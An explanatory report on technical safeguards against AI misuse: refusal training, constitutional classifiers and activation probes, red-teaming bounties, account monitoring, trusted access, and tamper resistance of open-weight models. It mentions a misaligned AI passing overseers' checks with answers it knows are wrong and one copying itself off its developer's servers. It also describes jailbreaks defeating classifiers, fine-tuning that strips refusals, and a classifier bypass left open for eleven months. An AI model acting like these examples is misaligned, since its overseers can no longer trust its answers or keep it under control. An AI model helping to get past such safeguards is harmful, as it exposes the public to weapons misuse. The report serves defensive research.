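# Technical misuse safeguards that only AI developers and machine learning researchers can build

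## What does comparative advantage say about misuse and misalignment?

Technical misuse safeguards make it harder for people to do deliberate harm with artificial intelligence (AI). Some change the AI model itself, as when a developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Others are added around the model, such as software that reads conversations and flags suspicious ones. A few are used outside AI systems, such as tools that check synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Most of these safeguards require skill in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, and many also require access to the inside of a model, which often only its developer has.

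People with that skill are also in demand to work on misalignment, because AI safety researchers worry that AI systems may come to pursue aims nobody gave them. A common argument is that technical researchers should focus on this problem and leave human wrongdoers to the police, security agencies and other institutions that already deal with them. The argument is based on comparative advantage, an idea from economics. Whether that idea supports it depends on what those other institutions can do.

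### Two kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system's help. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm. In the misuse example, an AI system helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure. In the misalignment example, an AI system gives confident answers that pass its human overseers' checks, although it "knows" the answers are wrong (Shah and colleagues use the word in a very broad sense). They sort risks by whether the adversary is the user or the AI system, because the two require different defences.

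A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off its developer's servers, which Shah and colleagues count as a mixture of misuse and misalignment. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a case that is harder to classify. Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will make his firm thrive. He suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as firms buy petrol vehicles while believing in climate change. If the systems end up with everything, their values will have prevailed, yet Bob and people like him will have knowingly chosen that outcome. Grace regards this as a natural way for an economy to go wrong rather than an unusual exception.

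In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that once AI systems act as agents, misusing one means telling it to do something by itself, and everything after that instruction looks much like misalignment. He would speak instead of "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AI systems that grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge of them. If he is right about the technical side, work on one problem also makes some progress on the other, so the choice between them matters less. How much progress is an empirical question. The distinction still seems useful for deciding who should do the work, since the police can find and charge a hacker but have no comparable way of dealing with a model.

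### What a would-be misuser has to get past

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to write, describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data, mostly from the internet, and can remove material that contains dangerous knowledge. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it helpful and teach it to refuse harmful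 requests.

A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a police force or a public health agency will not usually have one of its own to test safeguards on. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is also easier than removing the capability behind them, which Shah and colleagues write that researchers have so far been unable to do. A model that refuses to explain something may therefore still contain the knowledge.

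A misuser's next step depends on how the developer has released the model. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The developer can see the traffic, filter the model's inputs and outputs, ban users, and fix a weakness for everyone at once. Someone who wants dangerous help from a hosted model will therefore usually look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to withhold. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made their systems harder to jailbreak, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

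Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. This lets researchers study the model closely, people with little money adapt it to a neglected language or a medical clinic, and users keep sensitive data on their own computers. But users also control everything that the developer of a hosted model would control. A misuser can fine-tune the refusals away or delete the code that filters requests, and the developer won't see it happen and can't recall the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that reliable defences have been studied less for these models than for closed ones.

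Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones in ability, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. A safeguard that works only on hosted models may therefore help for only a limited time before a similar ability is available without it.

### Who gives up least

David Ricardo set out the classical theory of comparative advantage in 1817 to explain why England and Portugal could both gain from trading cloth for wine, even if Portugal needed less labour to make either. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less other valuable work than anyone else would have to, even if someone else does the task better.

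The following example, with invented figures, applies comparative advantage to AI safety. A technical researcher and a security analyst can each spend a year on either misuse or misalignment.

| | Misalignment progress in a year | Misuse reduction in a year | Misalignment progress given up per unit of misuse reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 10 units | 8 units | 1.25 units |
| Security analyst | 1 unit | 4 units | 0.25 units |

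The researcher is better at both jobs, but gives up 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 units of misalignment progress for each unit of misuse reduction, while the analyst gives up only 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. If both split their year evenly, together they produce 5.5 units of misalignment progress and 6 of misuse reduction. If the analyst instead spends the whole year on misuse and produces 4 units, the researcher can supply the other 2 in a quarter of the year and spend the rest on misalignment. Misuse reduction is still 6, but misalignment progress rises to 7.5 without either person working harder or becoming more skilled.

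So far this favours the common argument, but the table doesn't show the relative value of the two kinds of progress. Suppose one unit of misuse reduction is worth *w* units of misalignment progress. The researcher's year is then worth 10 on misalignment and 8*w* on misuse, so misuse is the better choice if *w* is above 1.25. The analyst's year is worth 1 on misalignment and 4*w* on misuse, so the analyst's threshold is 0.25. If *w* is between 0.25 and 1.25, the researcher should work on misalignment and the analyst on misuse. If *w* is above 1.25, both should work on misuse, even though the researcher has a comparative advantage in misalignment.

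People who use comparative advantage in career decisions often look only at who can supply the work and forget how much anyone needs it. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post about hiring, describes someone who is the world's best at tuning one company's obscure database and who therefore concludes that they should keep doing it.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, works through a similar example in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* Carlie would achieve 2 units of impact in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would achieve 1 or 4. If outreach has room for both, both should go there, for a total of 11, regardless of comparative advantage. But if each field needs just one person, comparative advantage matters. Carlie should then do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8, because swapping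 them yields only 6. Dave takes the job he is worse at, even though Carlie would do it better.

This depends on Dave responding to what Carlie does. If he is going into outreach regardless, a second person there adds nothing, and Carlie should do research after all. 80,000 Hours concludes that comparative advantage matters most when roles have diminishing returns or depend on each other, when people adjust to one another's choices, and when a group's skills are poorly matched to its needs. The condition about adjusting is the difficult one for AI safety, because a researcher who leaves misuse to the security agencies is counting on them to notice the gap and fill it.

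### The argument for misalignment, and an objection

With the economics in place, the argument for concentrating on misalignment has three premises:

1. Misuse already has institutions with the motive and the skill to fight it.
2. Misalignment has few such institutions.
3. Technical researchers are scarce, so a year that one of them spends on misuse is a year lost to misalignment.

If all three hold, technical researchers should work on misalignment and let others handle misuse.

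The claim about existing institutions has considerable merit. Over the past century, states have built up treaties and diplomatic norms that limit the use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* recounts. Police pursue fraud and terrorism whether or not the culprit used a chatbot. Governments also have some things that AI companies lack, such as the classified intelligence about threats that Bengio and colleagues mention. Developers need this intelligence to protect their models from theft but mostly cannot see it. However, *Catastrophic AI misuse* warns that AI may help people invent new weapons faster than institutions can adapt.

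The claim that misalignment lacks institutions to deal with it was probably stronger a few years ago. *AI regulation is unsafe*, an older essay sceptical of government action in general, said that rules against misuse were like the regulation of any other technology, but that no government was prepared even to consider regulating misalignment. Since then, more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated experts to advise on the report by Bengio and colleagues, which has a section on loss of control over AI systems, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn companies' voluntary safety practices into law. These changes have narrowed the asymmetry, but much of it seems to remain, because no government has decades of practice with misaligned AI, as many have with counter-terrorism.

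The objection targets the word "misuse" in the first premise. Misuse reduction consists of very different tasks, but the table above treats it as one, at which the analyst is half as productive as the researcher. Some of these tasks suit the analyst well, such as vetting customers who want to use a dangerous capability, or the detective work of tracing a criminal group. Others involve changing a model, or training a classifier, which is a model that scores text, or another model's internal activity, as harmful or harmless. An analyst without machine learning skill or access to the model will produce close to nothing if asked to train models to withstand jailbreaks, build classifiers to monitor hosted models, remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, filter that knowledge out of the training data, make an open-weight model's safeguards hard to remove, mark AI-made content so that others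 can recognise it, or build the machine learning tools needed for biological and cyber defence.

The way AI companies organise their work fits this picture. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with experts in policy, enforcement, threat intelligence, data science, engineering and other fields. Anthropic also set up a separate research group for jailbreak robustness, automated testing by simulated attack, and monitoring. In a recruitment notice, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the company asked for machine learning experts to work on classifiers and on probes that read a model's internal activity. The notice is weak evidence because it shows only what one company believes it needs, and people from elsewhere might be able to learn the job.

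The two sets of tasks also overlap somewhat. Anthropic invites outside security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of the cybersecurity safeguards on its Fable 5 model, so people with an analyst's background can evidently help find weaknesses, though not necessarily fix them. In the same announcement, Anthropic says that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, which suggests that the institutions in the first premise are not yet well placed even to judge this part of the work.

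If "misuse reduction" in the invented example now means only building classifiers, and the analyst can produce 0 units of it instead of 4, the analyst would give up a unit of misalignment progress without reducing misuse at all. The researcher could no longer leave the task to someone who would give up less misalignment progress to do it, so in this two-person world either the researcher builds the classifiers or nobody does.

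The researcher still should not necessarily build them. The researcher's own figures have not changed, so a unit of this work must still be worth more than 1.25 units of misalignment progress to justify the switch. But the researcher can no longer stay out on the grounds that somebody else will do the work at a lower opportunity cost. *w* may also be higher, because if nobody else is doing a task, its most valuable parts are probably still undone. People in this field call such problems neglected. Safety researchers disagree about how high *w* is, and the calculation changes again for a third party who has machine learning skill but would never have worked on misalignment.

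### Weak actors and powerful ones

The bundle also needs dividing by who the misuser is. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two threats that are both called misuse. In one, currently weak actors gain the ability to do enormous harm. His standard example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design biological weapons beyond its own competence. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried seriously to produce such weapons and failed, and the fear is that an AI system could give a similar group the expertise that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Shlegeris adds that this is a huge problem only if AI does not strengthen defenders as much as attackers.

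The other threat is that people who are already powerful gain far more power over everyone else. A head of government might use AI to stage a coup from within and then run a regime with surveillance on a scale impossible today. The chief executive of an AI company might also try to take over a country.

Refusals, classifiers and the removal of dangerous knowledge mainly defend against weak actors. They restrict what users can get from a model, but a chief executive or a government that controls the model can have them switched off. Shlegeris suggests countering powerful actors with security measures against insiders and with more transparency about what AI companies are doing, which would make a small conspiracy harder to hide. He suspects that people who talk about misuse in general count work on the terrorist problem as work on the dictator problem too, and that the dictator problem gets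 too little attention as a result.

One commenter on his post was less sure that refusals are useless here. If the model that a company's staff use every day reliably refuses to help with a takeover, a chief executive planning one would need a version without the refusal training, and the company can control who gets access to that version. If the everyday model were easy to jailbreak, those controls would achieve little unless the company restricted its own staff so heavily that their work suffered. The commenter conceded that powerful people can do much of their damage through ordinary-looking tasks, such as closer surveillance of dissidents, where refusals would be close to useless. The comment is therefore a reason to think that robust refusals can help restrain insiders, but not that they can protect against a government that takes a model over.

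Ngo makes a related point about biological weapons. He says that most of the worst ones have probably come from state militaries, rather than from the terrorists most people focus on, and that militaries will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes a model's weights. Open-weight models might even be worth encouraging against such adversaries, because they help defenders.

The division also affects the first premise of the argument for misalignment, that misuse already has willing opponents. Police and security agencies have strong motives to stop a terrorist but may have much less motive to stop the government that commands them. The premise is therefore weakest for misuse by governments, where refusals and classifiers also help least.

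## How do developers stop users of a hosted model from getting dangerous help?

The developer of a hosted model can see every request and every answer, so it has several chances to stop misuse. It can train the model to refuse, block an exchange while the model is still writing, and ban users whose history looks suspicious. Developers combine these measures because each one misses some misuse.

### Refusal training

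After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers add that tendency in fine-tuning, usually with both examples and rewards. Each example pairs a request with a good answer, such as a refusal for someone who wants help making a nerve agent, or a proper explanation for a medical student who asks how nerve agents affect the body. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like these more likely.

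When developers train a model with rewards, the model writes its own answers, and human raters or another AI model score them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Refusing a dangerous request earns a high score, but refusing a harmless one earns a low score, because rewarding every refusal would produce a model that refuses nearly everything.

Models trained this way usually refuse plainly worded dangerous requests but can fail on unusual ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. One is that developers train the model towards aims that can conflict, such as following instructions and avoiding harm, and some inputs lead the model to put instructions first. The other is that refusal training covers far fewer kinds of input than pretraining, so a model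 may understand an oddly worded request without having learned to refuse it.

Developers can add each newly discovered failure to the training examples, but there are far too many possible inputs to cover them all. A separate classifier has the same problem, because it also learns from examples. But it has only one task, so training for helpfulness can't interfere with it, and the developer can retrain it after a new attack without changing the main model. An attacker also has to find an input that gets past both the classifier and the model's own refusals.

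### Constitutional classifiers

In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published a design called constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block, here covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model uses the rules to write synthetic examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and the developer fine-tunes a smaller model on them until it can tell the two apart. The developer can therefore train the classifier without waiting for examples of real misuse.

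The 2025 system had two such classifiers, one to score the user's request and the other to score the main model's answer as it appeared. If either score passed a threshold, the system stopped the exchange.

Written rules also make it easier to change what the classifier blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company revised the model's classifier after it blocked too much legitimate biology. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The new version blocks many fewer harmless biology requests than the launch version, while still generally blocking harmful requests and dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Biologists can evidently contribute a good deal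 to this work without knowing any machine learning, but they need others to retrain the classifier.

The 2025 system had two drawbacks that made it hard to use in a real product. It added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents the system's successor. At that rate, a service handling 100 million requests a day would refuse 380,000 of them, nearly all presumably from people with no interest in weapons.

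Cunningham and colleagues tested the design's resistance to attack by building their own version and paying people to break it, a practice known as red-teaming. The participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the dangerous questions in a subject. They had eight target questions about weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

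Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Four of these attacks worked on all eight questions, and participants estimated that each of the four took 27 hours to find on average. The attacks succeeded partly because one of the classifiers saw only the answer, and some answers look harmless without the user's question.

### Reading the whole exchange at lower cost

The obvious remedy is to let one classifier see both the request and the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request, then scores the answer in small batches of text, with the whole conversation in view. Red-teamers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the only attack that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the 2025 design, because a larger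 model had to read all the answers.

A small classifier, about a third of the size of the more accurate one, screened all traffic and passed on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total. Together with updated models and some engineering improvements, this reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4. A flag from the small classifier leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the developer can make it oversensitive without annoying users. Red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities at about the same rate as before, and none of these produced detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

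The last step was to stop using a separate model for the first screening. As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has worked out about the text so far. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

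Here the *a*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), then turns *z* into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so needed by a small separate classifier.

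Training the probe is difficult because each training conversation is labelled harmful or harmless as a whole, but the probe has to judge an answer while it is still being written. If two conversations open with the same innocent chemistry question and only one later turns dangerous, the shared opening appears once under each label. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening.

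The researchers dealt with this by giving each position in the text a training weight proportional to e^*z*, where *z* is the probe's score at that position, so high-scoring positions count most. The harmless opening of a conversation that later turns dangerous gets a low score and has little effect on training, so the probe can keep its score low until the dangerous part. A very high score in a harmless conversation gets a very large weight, so training strongly discourages it. The probe also averages its scores over 16 tokens during training, which prevents one odd word from setting it off.

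On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a separate classifier built on a small Claude model. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. This is probably because the probe and the classifier tend to make mistakes on different exchanges, while two classifiers that process the same text tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

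These figures probably overstate performance somewhat. The stored attacks came from people who were trying to beat other systems and had no chance to adapt to the probe, and the researchers chose the best mix of the two scores using the test data. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

The final system therefore got a new round of red-teaming. It runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of that traffic to a separate classifier, and combines the classifier's score with the probe's. The following table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for all four systems.

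| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is the clearest achievement. If the rebuilt 2025 design added about 23% to the cost of running a model, as the original did, the final system would add less than 1%, which is less likely to deter a company from using it.

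Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the original 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better training data, models or thresholds, not the new architecture. The average over all traffic is also a poor guide to how often the system refuses biologists, whose ordinary requests are much closer than most people's to the ones it is meant to block.

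Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries trying to break the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. This is encouraging, but one vulnerability is little data for estimating a rate. If the final system were as easy to break as the 2025 design, a difference at least this favourable would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence for reading answers in context is stronger when all three newer systems are pooled, since they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. However, the researchers changed the questions and bounties between some of the tests, which may account for part of the difference.

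A May 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues gives more reason for caution. It found that 28 jailbreaks lowered the small Claude Haiku 4.5's performance on tests of scientific ability by an average of 33.1%, but lowered the much stronger Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%. The researchers also tried an automated attack on the three Claude models that constitutional classifiers protected at the time. Depending on the model, between 92% and 100% of their 25 harmful biology prompts got past the classifier, and each model lost less than 5% of its ability. The sample is small, but the result is too lopsided for that to matter much. The January red-teaming shows that the system can hold off skilled people competing for a bounty, but it probably can't hold off attackers with good automated tools.

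Outsiders have helped find such weaknesses. Expert red-teamers at British and American government institutes supplied some of the 28 jailbreaks. But only someone who can read the model's activations while it runs can add a probe. A security company could train a text classifier for another company's model, but it could add a probe only if the developer gave it access to those activations.

### Catching the person instead of the query

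An automated attack usually has to send many inputs before one works. A classifier that scores each exchange separately will not detect this pattern, but a person reviewing the whole account might. This is one reason developers also monitor accounts and have people review the most suspicious ones.

When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that such monitoring could prevent catastrophic misuse even if models remained easy to jailbreak. His argument assumes a small team of bioterrorists without top experts, who keep getting stuck and need the equivalent of many hours of advice. Getting that advice would probably take hundreds of queries, perhaps thousands, and the developer would need to catch only one of them to ban the user and call the police.

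Greenblatt proposes removing dangerous biology from the main model's training data and offering it through a separate service for people who need it. Several different models would monitor that service, and people would review the most suspicious activity. Users would learn they had been flagged only when the developer banned them, so they could not find a way past the monitors by trial and error.

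He illustrates this with some simple arithmetic. Suppose that the developer can afford to have people check 0.1% of queries. Since real misuse is rare, this is nearly the same as a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that the monitors wrongly flag one harmless request in a thousand. Suppose also that, at this setting, they catch any given harmful query only 5% of the time, and that a misuser needs 100 queries. The chance of missing all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance of catching the misuser is

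1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

A monitor that misses 19 harmful queries out of 20 can therefore still catch almost every misuser. This result is correct given the assumptions, but the assumptions may not hold in practice.

The number of queries matters most. If a misuser needs only 10, the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. At 30 queries, it is about 79%. Greenblatt says 1 to 30 really good answers might be enough, though he doubts that this kind of help would make much difference to a bioterrorist. A commenter pointed out that the few queries that slip through might do a lot of damage if the model surpasses human experts. Greenblatt agreed, but thought AI might have transformed the world by then anyway.

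The risk also grows with the number of misusers. If 200 people try independently and each has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%. Greenblatt anticipated this and proposed that, once more than three police investigations were open, the developer would have to shut the service or make its monitoring much more reliable. If the attempts came one after another, this rule would greatly reduce the risk, because the chance that one of the first four escapes detection is only about 2%. It would help much less if many people tried at the same time, or if investigations took months to open.

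Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Raising 0.95 to the power of 100 treats each query as having a separate 5% chance of being caught, but a misuser who has found a way to fool the monitors can use it again. Suppose, for illustration, that half of misusers know a trick that always works, and that the monitors catch 10% of the other half's queries. The average catch rate is still 5%, but over 100 queries the monitors will catch nearly everyone without the trick and nobody with it. The overall chance of detecting a misuser is therefore about 50%, not 99.4%.

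A universal jailbreak is almost by definition a trick of this kind, and the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested is close to the worst case. Combining different kinds of monitor should help, as it did with the probe and the classifier, because a trick that gets past one may not get past the other. Banning users early may also stop them from finding the trick, unless they can get new accounts or practise on a similar system elsewhere.

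Greenblatt thinks the developer can tolerate missing more harmful queries about cybercrime than about biology. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't far better than they are does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. He estimates that limiting the harmful queries that get through to 100,000 might keep the damage below $100 million, whereas in biology a few hundred might be too many.

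### What weak monitors cost

Aidan O'Gara, another AI safety researcher, replied that the plan still relies on automated monitors, and that weak monitors make it more expensive or less effective. He estimated the cost of having people read every query. A ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 10 queries a day sends about 300 a month. At 15 seconds each, checking them takes 75 minutes, which costs $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour, nearly the whole subscription. If a monitor could reliably clear 99% of queries, the cost would fall by 99%, but O'Gara noted that attacks on various detection systems often succeeded at least half the time.

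Greenblatt answered that the monitor doesn't need to clear queries reliably. People would review only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and he had already shown that catching 5% of harmful ones could be enough. O'Gara accepted that models at the time could probably do this, but he worried that new attacks, and models that also read images, would make it harder. He added that nobody had publicly built or tested the whole system of monitoring and human review.

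Greenblatt seems right that human review can be cheap. At O'Gara's lower wage, checking 0.1% of a subscriber's queries would cost less than a cent a month. But 15 seconds is not long enough to decide whether a question about a virus is part of a vaccine project. If a virologist who earns $100 an hour spent ten minutes on each flagged query, the cost would be about $5 per subscriber per month. With a weaker monitor, the developer might have to review 1% of queries to catch the same share of harmful ones, which would cost $50, well over the subscription price. These figures are illustrative, but they show that better classifiers can save money as well as catch more people. They also support Greenblatt's idea of a separate biology service, where the expensive reviewers would have far fewer users to monitor.

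### Eleven months without the classifiers

All of these calculations assume that the traffic reaches a monitor. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that a large amount of traffic had gone unmonitored for nearly a year. This traffic came from contractors whom outside companies had hired to talk to Claude models and give feedback for training.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025 but left its contractor feedback platforms uncovered until April 2026. In that time, roughly 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the model, produced about 133 million exchanges on those platforms. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers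 received no warnings. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the hiring companies could not have screened out a would-be weapons builder, and that such a person could probably have been hired by one of them.

When it discovered the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other red-teaming. Staff checked the remaining 62 by hand and found none in which the model had given an attacker usable help, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026).

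The gap therefore seems to have done no harm, unless the search missed something. It is still a serious failure, because a misuser on those platforms would not have needed a jailbreak. The blogger thezvi, commenting on the company's document in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the main worry is that similar mistakes probably exist elsewhere. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would suspect that they had avoided the classifiers rather than fooled them. He also mentions a second incident, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic has since raised the risk rating in its February 2026 report from "very low" to "low".

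In both incidents, Anthropic needed someone to check regularly that every route to the model passed through the safeguards, for instance by sending harmless test requests that should trigger an alarm. More research on classifiers would not have prevented either incident. These checks are ordinary security engineering, and someone without machine learning skills could do them if Anthropic let them see how its systems were set up.

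### When the suspicious user is a scientist

Working classifiers face a different problem when requests look like legitimate science. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic says it knows of no other private company that has published evidence of this kind. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

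In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research might help with vaccines, but the application named a military institute as the site. Anthropic's investigators found that the request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers had also arranged to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

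Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments. The operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the same chikungunya research, which now described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains.

The classifiers worked better in the second case. A researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, the researcher did all of the work with two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This is Anthropic's own estimate, but it illustrates how a classifier can be useful even when it doesn't stop someone completely, by limiting them to a weaker model.

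In the remaining cases the classifiers blocked little or nothing. One person used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier allowed the work because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers used Claude to redesign toxins in state-supported programmes, largely for medical purposes. One of the two told Claude to keep the substances' identity vague in progress reports.

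Anthropic had designed the classifier to allow work like the toxin projects. It is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these projects involved trained scientists working on new compounds. The company concludes that no classifier can reliably tell what such scientists intend, since they may write the same words whether they want to make a painkiller or a poison. A stricter threshold would block more useful work as well as more dangerous work.

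These cases also raise problems for Greenblatt's plan. He was concerned with small groups that lack expertise, but these users were working scientists, several with state support. The orthopoxvirus application came from an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A developer can't easily count one person's suspicious queries on a shared account like that. Banning an account also does little to stop an operator who can open new ones within days or send the same question to another company's model.

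Anthropic selected these five cases, so they can't show how common such cases are. The company gives a slightly broader picture from a search of 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions, where it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also can't describe cases it failed to notice.

Anthropic proposes keeping the classifiers for the most dangerous content and offering help with advanced biology only through trusted access programmes, in which users first show who they are and where they work. It would also keep records of conversations long enough to investigate misuse. The developer would still have to build the classifiers and connect them to the list of approved users. But confirming that a virologist works at a particular laboratory, and that the laboratory is genuine, doesn't require machine learning. Universities,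 public health agencies and intelligence services may well be better at it than an AI company.

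## Can a trained model be made to forget dangerous knowledge for good?

Classifiers, account bans and trusted access programmes work only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Once the weights are public, the only safeguard left is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can remove that tendency, and even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken it.

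Most misusers don't need to know how to strip a model's safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, points out that one skilled team can do it and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

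Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how well refusals survive tampering. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and method, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0, for no help, to 1, for specific and convincing help. The most damaging attack on each model produced a score above 0.74, even for five models that researchers had trained to resist attacks.

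A refusal leaves the model's knowledge in place, so researchers have also tried to remove the knowledge itself and make it hard to restore.

### Measuring how hard a safeguard is to undo

Tamper resistance is how much effort someone needs to undo a safeguard when they can change the model's weights. Researchers often measure it in training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights once, so a 500-step attack with 16 examples per step uses 8,000 examples. Researchers can also measure tamper resistance by the number of examples, the amount of computing or the financial cost.

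Enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal expensive. There is a limit to how expensive removal needs to be, because an attacker who would have to spend a large fraction of the cost of pretraining could train a new model without safeguards instead.

A test of tamper resistance also has to check that the model is still useful. Replacing all the weights with random noise would keep the dangerous knowledge from attackers completely, but it would also make the model useless. Usefulness matters after an attack too, because an attacker gains little from a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason.

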